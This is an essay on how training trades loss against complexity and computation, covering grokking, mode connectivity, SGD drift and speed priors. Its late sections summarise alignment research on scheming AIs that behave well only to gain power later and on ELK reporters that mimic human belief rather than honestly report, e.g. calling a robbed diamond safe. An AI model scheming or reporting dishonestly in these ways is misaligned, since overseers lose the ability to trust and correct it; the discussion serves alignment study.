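Jacot proves that when γ is greater than 2, this set of functions is convex up to a constant. The average of any number of functions from the set can be approximated at the same rate, with c larger by at most a factor that depends only on γ. This is surprising because the obvious way to average a million functions is to build a circuit for each one.

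The proof avoids this by sampling. The error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so estimating the average to within ε takes about 1/ε² sampled functions. Full precision for all of them would still take too much computation, so the proof uses rough circuits for many sampled functions and adds precise corrections for only a few. A few are enough because the corrections are small. If γ is greater than 2, most of the computation goes into the few precise circuits, and the total grows no faster than the computation needed for a single function. If γ is less than 2, the sampling alone takes more computation than that. Jacot calls the region above 2 "harder than Monte Carlo", after the standard name for estimation by random sampling, and estimates γ at about 18 for language models, based on how their error falls with more data.

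Convexity would limit how poorly a fixed penalty on complexity can work. Suppose f is accurate and complex, g is simpler and less accurate, and a third function is a weighted average of the two. Its squared error is at most the same weighted average of their errors. Its complexity, using the measure Jacot calls a norm, is at most a constant times the same weighted average of their complexities. The front between error and complexity therefore can't have very deep dents, where a fixed penalty would miss good compromises.

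How deep a dent can still be depends on the constant in the proof. For γ = 18, that constant is about 3.2 in the norm. Because the norm is based on the γ-th root of the number of gates, this becomes 3.2 to the 18th power in gates, a factor of more than a billion. This is a loose upper limit, and the true factor may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't rule out large jumps in the size of real circuits.

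The second part of the argument connects circuits to residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running signal. Jacot introduces a score for a network's weights, which in simplified form is

R(θ) = Σᵢ |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖

Each weight contributes to R in proportion to its size and to how strongly the output depends on it. A rough argument suggests that a network can keep only about R²/ε² connections without its output changing by more than ε. In the two-weight network with an input of 1, R is 2|ab|, so it equals 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). R therefore avoids the rescaling problem that makes the squared norm misleading.

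Jacot's main theorem uses a more complicated version of R. It shows that, under some smoothness conditions, functions with small circuits also have low-scoring networks, and vice versa. But minimising the score guarantees only that the resulting circuit is no larger than the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest possible circuit had a million gates, the resulting one could have a trillion.

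Convexity here is a property of the functions networks compute, not of their weights. The simplest way to average two networks is to run both and average their outputs, which takes more computation than running either one alone. Jacot acknowledges that circuits approximating the same function at different levels of precision may have nothing in common. A family of circuits could therefore include every combination of size and error even if small edits can't turn one circuit into the next.

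The results also assume that networks can be as large as necessary, and Jacot doesn't prove that training minimises the score. He reports preliminary signs that convexity removes barriers between settings in the limit of very large networks. He expects it to be harder to show that gradient descent gets past saddle points, where the loss is locally flat but not at a minimum. Each escape from a saddle seems to correspond roughly to learning a new part of the circuit. If so, training could proceed in distinct steps even in a convex setting.

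### When the best solution jumps

Bayesian learning gives the clearest case for sudden switches. It starts with a probability distribution over all settings of the weights and updates that distribution as data arrive. For n data points, a region around a solution with loss L and learning coefficient λ has a score, called its free energy, of roughly

nL + λ log n

where log is the natural logarithm. The region with the lowest score receives most of the probability. Dividing by n turns the score into L + λ(log n)/n, which is the loss plus a price times complexity. The price, (log n)/n, falls as the amount of data grows, so more data makes complex solutions more worthwhile.

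Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.02 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.01 and λ = 50.

| Data points n | Score of simple solution | Score of complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 | 561 |
| 42,600 | 959 | 959 |
| 100,000 | 2,115 | 1,576 |

The two solutions are equally probable near n = 42,600. The switch is sharp because the ratio of their probabilities depends exponentially on the difference between their scores. If the formula is exact, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it within about 1,000 data points.

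An intermediate solution can replace the large switch with two smaller ones, but only if it is good enough. One with L = 0.012 and λ = 30 would have the lowest score from about n = 25,350 until the complex solution overtakes it near n = 116,700. One with L = 0.018 and the same λ would never have the lowest score, for the same reason that a fixed penalty on cost skipped the middle network in the earlier three-network example.

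*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports such a switch in a real, though very small, network. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane. In one solution, five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, six arrows form a hexagon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it constrains three more parameters: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and a bias, a number the network adds to the output.

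Adding the sixth arrow to the pentagon also changes the other five. The angle between neighbouring arrows shrinks from 72° to 60°, their length grows from 1.17 to 1.32, and the biases of the original five go from −0.28 to −0.62. So dropping an input to make the network simpler means changing how it represents all the others.

The free-energy formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, they saw the switch between 600 and 700. They also trained networks by SGD on 1,000 data points. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at known solutions, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell. But no run switched from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that this switch may be very unlikely at any given step of SGD.

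Bayesian switches and jumps in training are therefore different events. The Bayesian distribution can shift its weight between distant regions, whereas SGD has to move through parameter space to get from one to the other. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that every jump in training has a matching Bayesian switch. Their analysis supported this for most of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for two.

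### Grokking

Complexity rose during training in the polygon experiments, but it seems to fall in grokking. A grokking network initially fits its training data but does badly on new data. After much more training, its accuracy on new data suddenly rises. Researchers often study this with modular addition, where memorising the training answers and learning the rule are clearly different solutions.

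Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. They derive formulas for λ in networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, a typical solution has

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

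as long as K isn't too large. With p = 53 and K = 100, λ is 7,900, almost half the number of weights. If a solution needs only 20 distinct units, and certain other conditions hold, λ drops to 1,580. In this case a lower λ goes with a network that could be smaller and faster, once someone removed or merged the spare units.

In grokking, unlike in the Bayesian switches, the amount of data stays fixed and both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so the network can become simpler without increasing its training loss. If the generalising solution has a lower λ at the same loss, the memorising network was never on the Pareto front. Grokking is then evidence that a network can stay at a needlessly complex solution for a long time and still reach a simpler one. It is only weak evidence about how accuracy trades off against simplicity for networks already on the front.

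Free energy may indicate which solution is better, but Cullen and colleagues treat predicting when a network will move to it as a separate question. They find that estimates of λ during training track the start of generalisation, which makes λ a useful indicator but doesn't explain why generalisation is delayed.

Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy predicts the delay, by analogy with the speed of chemical reactions. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, the delay was related to the change in free energy in the expected direction, but the fit was poor. A similar test on 60 networks of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied was inconclusive, because the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected the jumps. The speed of a chemical reaction depends on the barrier between the two states as well as the difference in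 their energies, and Lakkapragada suggests estimating such barriers next.

A sudden rise in accuracy also doesn't require a sudden change in the weights. Suppose a general circuit strengthens steadily from 0 to 1 during training, and the network answers a new question correctly once the circuit outweighs interference from memorised answers. If the interference is normally distributed across questions, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, accuracy rises from about 2% to 98% as the circuit's strength goes from 0.4 to 0.6. One algorithm can therefore replace another gradually, even though almost all of the rise in accuracy happens in the middle fifth of the process.

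### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

Simplification can be sudden at the scale of single circuits and gradual at the scale of the whole network. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent circuits of equal complexity, which together reduce its loss from 1 to 0. Their contributions rise in equal steps, from almost nothing for the least useful circuit to 0.002 for the most useful. As the penalty on complexity rises, the circuits drop out, starting with the least useful. Removing a fraction q of them raises the loss to about q², so removing half raises it to about 0.25. Each removal raises the loss by at most 0.002, so the curve would look smooth on a chart. With only ten circuits, the last jump would be 0.18, and with one circuit the loss would go straight from 0 to 1.

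For the curve to be smooth, the circuits must differ in efficiency as well as being small. If all 1,000 circuits removed the same loss per unit of complexity, they would all stop being worthwhile at the same penalty on complexity, and the best network would go from having all of them to having none. Memorised facts may behave like this, since each takes a similar number of bits and answers a single question.

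An average can also hide sudden losses of ability, like those Ersoy and colleagues saw in their digit classifier. In a network with thousands of skills, such losses might add up to a smooth curve even if each skill vanished abruptly. That curve would be smooth enough for trading total accuracy against total complexity, but it would not mean that any individual algorithm had become gradually simpler.

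### Do connected networks work the same way?

A path may lead from one algorithm to another even if the loss never jumps along it. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested this by giving image classifiers an easy shortcut. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that depended on the correct label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on the original photographs ignored it.

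Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if they are insensitive to the same changes in the input. For example, moving the box to a random position should affect only a network that uses the box. By this standard, their two kinds of ResNet-18 were clearly different. They could still connect the two with a simple curved path of low loss, but not with a straight line, even after reordering the units. Somewhere along the curve the network has to change what it relies on, but you can't tell where from the training loss.

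Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained networks can't be joined by a straight low-loss path, after allowing for symmetries, they must use different mechanisms. They prove this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer. The conjecture fits what Kwok and colleagues found, which is that networks with higher barriers between them had more different internal representations. Lubana and colleagues also report that Juneja and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in language tasks, where models that couldn't be connected by a straight line relied on different features of the text.

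Fine-tuning does not always remove a shortcut that a network has learned. Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images, 60% of which had a box whose position indicated the class, then fine-tuned it at a low learning rate on 2,500 images without boxes. The network reached 75.8% accuracy on images without boxes, but it still relied on the box when there was one. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when the box was in a random position, and when the box and the picture indicated different classes, the network chose the box's class 90.1% of the time.

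They then designed a fine-tuning method that raises the loss on the straight line back to the original network and encourages similar internal signals for images with and without boxes. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was about the same, at 74.1%. With the box in a random position it was 73.4%, and with the wrong picture it fell to 8.8%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. In this experiment, removing the shortcut meant moving to parameters separated from the original ones by a barrier of high loss on the straight line between them. If a simpler algorithm lies across a similar barrier, small adjustments to the existing one may never reach it.

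A straight path doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism, though, as Lubana and colleagues point out. Suppose a linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two cues that both equal the correct answer throughout the training data. The settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the training data perfectly but use different cues. Every setting on the line between them also fits perfectly and uses both cues, in proportions that change gradually, so one mechanism turns into the other by degrees. If the first cue later becomes unreliable, the errors depend smoothly on how much weight it has.

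The mixture is simpler than either end by one measure and more complex by another. At the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), the squared norm of the weights is 0.5, compared with 1 at either end, so a penalty on the squared norm would favour the mixture. But the midpoint needs two inputs and two multiplications, while each end needs only one input and one multiplication, so a penalty on computation would favour either end.

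The network that learned both digits and patterns illustrates the same problem. Its two sloped canyons meet at the trained network, so one could move from a network that uses only digits to one that uses only patterns by passing through the trained network, which uses both. In the essay's calculation, the loss would fall from 0.23 to 0.023 and then rise back to 0.23. The intermediate network is the most accurate of the three, but it is also the largest because it contains both algorithms. Accuracy changes smoothly when a network switches algorithms through such a mixture, but the network has to become more complex before it can become simpler.

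Language models can also mix two procedures by using them at different times. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested a halfway average of two Qwen3-4B models that seems to have done this. It reasoned explicitly in some answers and not in others, though the marker used to tell these answers apart was imperfect. Such a model doesn't have to run both procedures on every question, so its average computation can lie between theirs.

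## Does ordinary training move along the solution set?

A path of equally good settings affects a trained network only if something moves the network along it. The loss can't do this, because it is constant along the path. In the two-weight network, which outputs abx and has loss (ab − 1)², training on the loss alone stops at the first solution it reaches.

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. It changes the weights at the rates

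da/dt = −2(ab − 1)b

db/dt = −2(ab − 1)a

Both a² and b² therefore change at the rate −4(ab − 1)ab, so a² − b² stays constant. Training that starts at (2, 0) must end at about (2.06, 0.49), where a² − b² = 4 and ab = 1. A network that reaches (2, 0.5) stays there, although (1, 1) has the same loss and less than half the squared norm.

Larger networks have similar conserved quantities. For each ReLU unit in a network with one hidden layer, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared norms of its incoming and outgoing weights. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends the list to residual networks and transformers. In an attention layer, gradient flow preserves QQᵀ − KKᵀ, where Q and K are the query and key matrices, which one can change together without affecting the output. Most of these quantities come from symmetries, so they limit movement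 between parameter settings that compute the same function. In directions that would change the network's behaviour, gradient flow stops at a minimum because the gradient there is zero.

Real training takes finite steps, so it preserves these quantities only approximately. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, if the gradients stay bounded, the expected change after k steps of size η is at most proportional to η²k. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several step sizes, the changes scaled with η² as predicted. They saw the same scaling in a transformer trained to classify film reviews. The ResNet runs lasted only 50 steps, though, and the theory leaves out the normalization layers that transformers normally have.

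### A pull towards smaller weights

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as a squared-norm penalty. With the penalty p(a² + b²), the difference a² − b² decays as exp(−4pt). If p is 0.01, the difference halves about every 17 units of time, or 1,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. A network at (2, 0.5) drifts until both weights are about 0.995, and its error on the data never rises above about 0.0001.

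In larger networks too, weight decay makes each quadratic conserved quantity of this kind shrink exponentially towards zero, as Marcotte and colleagues show.

Weight decay can also change what a network does. The linear model from earlier outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its two cues always agree in the training data. Without weight decay, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ stays constant and a model at (1, 0) keeps using only the first cue. Weight decay moves the model towards using both cues equally. This takes an extra multiplication, so favouring small weights makes the model slower here.

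### A drift from noise

In the two-weight network without weight decay, one step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by exactly

1 − 4η²r²

where r is the network's error on that step, for an input of 1. The factor is 1 once the error is zero, so the drift stops there. But suppose the target is randomly 0.5 or 1.5 at each step instead of always 1. The average target is still 1, but r² now averages about 0.25, so a² − b² shrinks roughly as exp(−η²k) over k steps.

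| Learning rate η | Steps to halve a² − b² with weight decay (p = 0.01) | Steps with noisy targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,700 | 7,000 |
| 0.001 | 17,000 | 700,000 |
| 0.0001 | 170,000 | 70 million |

With a learning rate ten times smaller, weight decay needs ten times as many steps to move the network the same distance, while the noise needs a hundred times as many. If the learning rate falls quickly enough during training, for example in proportion to 1/k at step k, the noise never moves the network far, however long training lasts.

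*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) explains the general mechanism. Noise pushes the network off the solution set, and the slope of the loss pulls it back. After about 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, these effects balance and the network jitters at a distance of roughly √η from the set. The jitter has no preferred direction, but the loss is steeper in some places than in others, so the pulls back don't quite cancel. This leaves a small push of about η² per step along the set, which adds up to substantial movement after about 1/η² steps.

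Noisy targets push training towards lower sharpness, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. In the two-weight network, the sharpness at a perfect setting is 2(a² + b²), which is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

The theorem describes the limit in which the learning rate goes to zero. It assumes that the solution set is a smooth surface with the same number of curved directions everywhere, and that training starts close enough to reach it. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that, under its own assumptions, the loss falls to zero exponentially fast when training uses noisy targets and very small steps. The result about sharpness also requires the noise to be proportional to the curvature of the loss. Noisy targets produce noise of this kind, but other kinds of noise can push the network in other directions or make it wander at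 random along the surface.

Ordinary training doesn't add noise to the targets. If a network fits every example exactly, random batches add no noise either, because every example has a gradient of zero. Language models may be closer to the noisy case, since their error never reaches zero. Li, Wang and Arora don't test this, and their paper has no experiments on deep networks.

They do prove that the drift can find a simpler solution in a small model. The model multiplies each of d inputs by a coefficient u² − v², and only κ of the inputs affect the correct answer. Lowering the sharpness lowers the sum of the u² and v² terms, which drives the unneeded coefficients to zero. Training with noisy targets then needs a number of examples proportional to κ log d, while gradient descent without noise, starting from large weights, needs a number proportional to d. Deleting the unneeded inputs afterwards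 would make the model faster without changing its accuracy. As in the move from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1), the drift removes waste and involves no tradeoff with accuracy.

### What changes with Adam

Most large networks train with Adam or a variant of it instead of plain SGD. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) shows that Adam also drifts over about 1/η² steps, but in a different direction from SGD. With noisy targets, SGD lowers the sum of the curvatures along each weight, while Adam lowers the sum of their square roots.

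This helped in one experiment and hurt in another. On the sparse problem, where only 50 of the 10,000 inputs mattered, Adam's test loss dropped sharply at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually. When the task was to recover a matrix with a simple structure by multiplying several others together, Adam ended up with higher total curvature and higher test error than SGD. So even when noise moves networks along the solution set, where they end up depends on the optimiser.

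The theory assumes that Adam's running estimate covers a longer stretch of training as the learning rate falls. It also leaves out weight decay, so it doesn't cover AdamW, a common variant of Adam that includes it. The framework applies to several other optimisers, including Shampoo, though for Shampoo it gives no simple formula for what the drift lowers. The result also depends on noise. Li, Wen and Lyu cite work by Cattaneo and colleagues (2024) in which Adam without noise, over a shorter period and with typical settings, favoured sharper solutions.

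Adam can also reach the solution set at a different point than gradient flow does. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version that uses only the sign of each gradient, so every weight moves at the same speed. In the two-weight network with both weights positive, this preserves a − b instead of a² − b². From (2, 0.2), it leads to about (2.25, 0.45), while gradient flow leads to (2.05, 0.49). For larger linear networks and attention layers, they found numerically that simplified Adam preserves no such quantity. This leaves training less constrained in where it can go, but doesn't by itself move it along the solution set.

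### Staying near the start

In the essay *How To Think About Overparameterized Models*, Wentworth gives a simpler picture, in which training ends roughly at the point in the solution set nearest to where it started. The weights of large networks tend to change little during training. Close to the solution set, the loss also slopes straight towards the set rather than along it. Wentworth accepts that SGD's noise moves the network along the set, but expects this movement to average out.

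For the linear model with two cues, gradient descent goes straight to the nearest solution. In the two-weight network, this is only approximately true. From (2, 0), gradient flow reaches (2.06, 0.49), while the nearest perfect setting is (2.11, 0.47). The approximation is worse for starting points further from the solutions. From (3, 3), the two weights shrink together to (1, 1), but the nearest perfect settings are (2.62, 0.38) and (0.38, 2.62).

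In the two-weight network, the value of a² − b² carries some information about the starting weights through to the end of training. This holds even though, as one commenter objects, gradient descent takes each step from local information and keeps no record of where it began.

Wentworth then argues that a trained network is like a random draw from the initial distribution of weights, restricted to settings that fit the data. The argument relies on two more approximations: that the curvature of the solution surface varies little from place to place, and that the initial distribution is about as dense where training ends as where it starts. He says he hasn't seen anyone check them directly.

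The claim that noise averages out is compatible with the drift that Li, Wang and Arora describe, because the two apply to training runs of different lengths. In the example with noisy targets and a learning rate of 0.001, a² − b² shrinks by only 1% over 10,000 steps, so the network stays close to the solution it first reached. After a million steps, the difference has shrunk by 63%.

### Can training always find a way?

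If training always produced the kind of network it favoured most, the route it took wouldn't matter. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers this possibility while asking whether training could produce an AI that behaves well only to gain power later. He warns that "path dependence" covers several different questions. One is whether a new random start, or slightly different training settings, would give an importantly different network. Another is whether it matters that training has to build a network in small steps. The small steps could matter even if every run ended in the same place, because they might rule out the same alternatives every time.

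Carlsmith reports a view he has heard from Evan Hubinger and others that if training favours B over A, whether for its lower loss or for something like simplicity, then in a high-dimensional space SGD "can generally find a path from A to B". He also cites Mingard and colleagues (2020), who found that in some settings SGD gives similar results to drawing random weights until a network performs well enough, and he takes this as weak evidence that SGD's small steps don't matter. But Peleg and Hein found that extra width helped networks trained by SGD and not randomly drawn ones, so the resemblance has limits.

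Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter. He notes that evolution presumably also searches a space with very many dimensions, yet plausibly can't reach some designs because it has to build them in a certain order. The wheel is a possible example, though wheels may simply be a disadvantage in many natural environments.

Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, also describes how a barrier could arise. Suppose a model wants gold coins within a single training episode, and would earn more reward if it wanted them over all time, because it would then perform well in training to get more coins later. Dropping the time limit is simple to describe, but SGD changes the weights in tiny steps, in directions that raise reward. If wanting coins for slightly longer brings no extra reward, no gradient leads towards the larger change. Carlsmith considers this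 a relatively strong objection to the idea that SGD would turn such a model into a schemer, but he doesn't rule out a gradual route in a space with enough dimensions.

The argument for a gradual route is that a network is stuck only if no direction leads downhill, and more dimensions mean more directions. The three-layer toy network shows that this argument can fail. It outputs abcx, and with a penalty of p = 0.2 on its squared norm, its best setting has a loss of about 0.05. But if all three weights are zero, no small change helps, because the change in output is the product of three tiny numbers while the penalty grows with their squares. A network that starts with these weights therefore remains at a loss of 1. Adding units to the hidden layers doesn't help, for the same reason, although a wide network with random initial weights would probably start well away from zero.

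Even where a low-loss path exists, ordinary training may include no force that moves a network along it. Tian and colleagues, for example, had to pull one network towards the other at every step. Weight decay and noise do move networks along the solution set without needing a known endpoint, but they move them towards small weights or low sharpness, neither of which directly lowers running time.

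Evidence that separate training runs end differently is easier to find. Carlsmith lists several examples from Hubinger, including McCoy and colleagues (2019), who found that versions of the language model BERT trained on the same data sometimes generalized very differently. Carlsmith points out that this shows the starting weights matter, but is compatible with Mingard and colleagues' results, since random draws would also differ from one another. It is therefore weak evidence about whether small steps restrict what training can build.

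It does suggest that drift had not brought these runs together. In the two-weight network, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both drift to (1, 1), while (−2, −0.5), which is in a separate region, drifts to (−1, −1). Jumping between regions by chance is much slower than drifting within one. Li, Wang and Arora expect it to take a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/η. Kwok and colleagues found a barrier between networks after changing one initial weight. Those networks may have been drifting toward different points, or they may have stopped before they had drifted far.

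The theory is too imprecise to determine whether ordinary training lasts long enough for substantial drift along the solution set. The longest-trained version of BERT that Kwok and colleagues studied had trained for 2 million steps. If substantial drift takes 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, it would take 1 million steps at a learning rate of 0.001, which is within that run, but 100 million at 0.0001, which is far beyond it. The number of steps needed also depends on the strength of the noise and the shape of the loss, and neither Li, Wang and Arora nor Li, Wen and Lyu measured that number in a large network.

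## What would smooth tradeoffs imply about the algorithms that training produces?

Suppose that, by whatever route, training does bring a network to the best available compromise between loss and cost. Its learned algorithm would then have to meet a condition that economists know from the study of budgets. The argument has two premises:

1. Small changes to the network can exchange loss, complexity and computation for one another.
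2. Training ends at a setting where no such exchange is worth making.

A little extra capacity therefore lowers the loss by the same amount wherever in the algorithm it is added. If it lowered the loss more in one part than in another, shifting some capacity to the first part from the second would improve the network, and training would not have finished. An optimal network also has no part whose removal would save enough capacity to outweigh the increase in loss.

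For example, suppose a network has 30 units of capacity to divide between two parts, and its loss is

1/k₁ + 4/k₂

where k₁ and k₂ are the units each part gets. With 15 units each, the loss is 0.333. At that point, extra capacity lowers the loss by about 0.004 per unit in the first part and 0.018 per unit in the second, so capacity should move to the second. The gains from moving it stop when 1/k₁² = 4/k₂², which happens when the second part has twice as much as the first. The best split is therefore 10 and 20, with a loss of 0.3, and a marginal unit is worth 0.01 in both parts.

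That rate also applies to anything else the network might compute. If a new part takes 2 units, the original two parts have 28 left, and their lowest possible loss rises to 9/28, or about 0.321. The new part is worth including only if it lowers the loss by more than about 0.021. This is slightly more than 2 × 0.01 because each unit taken from the original parts raises their loss by more than the previous one did.

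If complexity and computation carry separate penalties, a part of an algorithm that adds to both is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than the sum of the added penalties. A part that doesn't lower the loss can still be worthwhile if it reduces the computation penalty by more than it increases the complexity penalty. Several arguments in AI alignment theory depend on this second case.

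### Priors as prices

Theorists often express such penalties as a prior, a preference among algorithms that applies before any data arrive. *cataloguing priors in theory and practice* describes simplicity and speed priors as ways of tilting an optimization towards solutions with certain properties. A simplicity prior halves an algorithm's probability for each extra bit in its description. The speed prior also halves it each time the running time doubles, so a program of b bits that runs for T steps has a penalty of b + log₂ T bits. This penalizes time very lightly, since running a program 2^100 times longer lowers its probability only as much as adding 100 bits to its description.

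In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Evan Hubinger uses "speed prior" for a family of priors. Some measure speed by the number of gates in a logic circuit or by its depth, the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Others combine a program's length with its average or worst-case running time.

### A model that reports what it knows

The 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, considers whether a penalty on computation could make an AI honest. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Researchers then train a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

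Two kinds of reporter could do equally well in training. A direct translator reports in words what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the simulator as translating the observations correctly, then filling in the rest by inference in the human's own model of the world. The two reporters give different answers when a thief has tampered with the camera so well that no person could tell. Humans can't label such cases, so the training loss can't distinguish the reporters, and the choice between them depends on other factors, such as speed and simplicity.

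With a large enough predictor, the translator is more complex than the simulator, so a penalty on complexity favors the simulator. The translator can be simpler when the predictor's concepts are close to human ones, because it needs only a definition for each concept, while the simulator needs a complete model of human reasoning. But the definitions get longer as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones, and the human model stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even "how many people are in the room" may take a very long definition.

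The ELK report presents penalising computation as more promising. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to do its own inference about what a human would conclude. If the simulator never has enough computation to do this perfectly, the translator's advantage could keep growing as models get larger. The advantage disappears if the training questions are easy, because the simulator's inference then takes a fixed amount of computation, while a translator that has to read a model with, say, 10^13 variables may need more and more as models grow.

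Even with hard questions, it is not enough for the translator to be faster. According to the report, direct translation must be "a cost-effective way to improve speed", meaning that no other change to the simulator saves more time relative to the complexity it adds. The invented figures below show why. All four reporters answer the training questions equally well, and the last column gives the penalty per step, in bits, at which each has the lowest total penalty.

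| Reporter | Description in bits | Steps per answer | Cheapest when a step costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 900 | less than 0.125 bits |
| Simulator with a shortcut | 1,050 | 500 | 0.125 to 2.25 bits |
| Direct translator | 1,500 | 300 | 2.25 to about 30 bits |
| Lookup table | 10,000 | 20 | more than about 30 bits |

With a penalty of 1 bit per step, the translator's total is 1,800 bits, lower than the plain simulator's 1,900. But the shortcut saves the simulator 400 steps and adds only 50 bits, so the improved simulator has the lowest total, at 1,550. The penalty has to be above 2.25 bits per step to select the translator, but if it is too high, it selects a lookup table that stores the answers to the training questions.

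If a larger predictor raises the translator's description to 5,000 bits, the translator is still faster than either simulator and shorter than the table, so it is still Pareto optimal. But it is no longer the best choice at any fixed exchange rate between bits and steps, because the best choice switches directly from the improved simulator to the table at about 18.6 bits per step. A fixed penalty skipped the middle network in the earlier three-network example for the same reason.

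*ELK prize results*, a later review of proposed solutions, mentions a counterexample in which the human simulator is much simpler and much faster than the translator. In that case, penalising complexity and computation cannot favour the translator, however the two penalties are weighted.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu also consider penalising the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it relies on, which rewards answering early. If the predictor works through events in order, it computes that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes whether anyone will notice. A translator could answer at that point, while a simulator would have to wait. Their counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera perfectly and only later decides whether to steal. A reporter could save time by stopping once the predictor has computed either that the diamond is safe or that a human would believe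 it is. It would then answer that the diamond is safe as soon as the thief had rigged the camera. If this rule saved any time in training, the speed penalty would favour it over honesty.

They are more optimistic about combining a speed penalty with checks that answers to many inputs are consistent. A dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent without information about which other inputs they would be checked against, so telling the truth might take the least computation. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, but it is less clear whether it would take little computation.

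The common-rate argument can help even if honest reporting isn't the best strategy overall. In a footnote, the ELK report says it would be enough for direct translation to be a useful step inside the best reporter, even if that reporter sometimes gave a different answer. The best reporter would then contain a working translator, which researchers might be able to extract. For this to happen, translation's benefits as one part of the algorithm would need to outweigh the computation and complexity it adds.

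### Objections to penalising computation

Hubinger doubts this will work because there may be no speed penalty of the required strength. A strong enough penalty on running time favours memorisation, so a usable prior must also penalise complexity. If the translator can be arbitrarily more complex than the simulator, the complexity penalty may outweigh the time the translator saves. He says he has found many extra terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that works without also including a simplicity prior.

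A speed penalty can make an algorithm generalize badly even when it doesn't produce a complete lookup table. In one of Hubinger's examples, an algorithm must predict the motion of spheres bouncing inside a cube, and during training each sphere collides only with its near neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair for collisions. A faster one checks only neighbouring pairs, but fails once the spheres mix. With 100 spheres and about six neighbours each, the faster program would check about 300 pairs instead of 4,950, so a speed prior would strongly favour it. Hubinger replies, in defence of the speed prior, that more varied training data, with plenty of mixing, would make the shortcut inaccurate. The common-rate argument depends on the data in the same way, because it measures the value of each part of an algorithm only by what that part contributes on the training inputs.

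The lookup table problem also depends on how one measures speed. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that finding an entry in a table of n items takes a circuit whose depth grows with log n. If the task is to return the last bit of the input, computing the answer directly is faster than looking it up. Hubinger replies that realistic tasks are unlikely to be solvable with such shallow circuits. The commenter also suggests counting the time signals take to cross a circuit laid out in three dimensions, which would make very large tables slow.

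Another difficulty is choosing the balance between speed and simplicity. Running time alone can't define a probability distribution over programs, because infinitely many programs run for the same number of steps and they can't all have the same positive probability. A prior on programs therefore needs a penalty on length too, and someone has to decide how large it should be. Counting the gates in a circuit avoids this choice, because the number of gates limits both computation and description length. But it fixes one particular tradeoff between the two, and Hubinger knows of no reason why that tradeoff should be the right one for ELK.

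Double descent seems to give more direct evidence against selecting for speed. As networks get larger, their error on new data can fall, rise to a peak at about the size where they can just fit all their training data, and then fall again. Smaller networks take less computation, so choosing the fastest network that fits the data would mean choosing one near that peak in error.

One reply to this objection depends on what counts as speed. Experiments on double descent usually vary a network's width, as another commenter notes, and a wider layer can do its extra operations in parallel. Hubinger accepts that depth may be a better measure and cites scaling research in which models with very different ratios of width to depth performed equally well. A penalty on depth might therefore do little harm. Carlsmith also reports Rohin Shah's reply that current models don't fit all their training data,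 so they may never reach the double descent peak.

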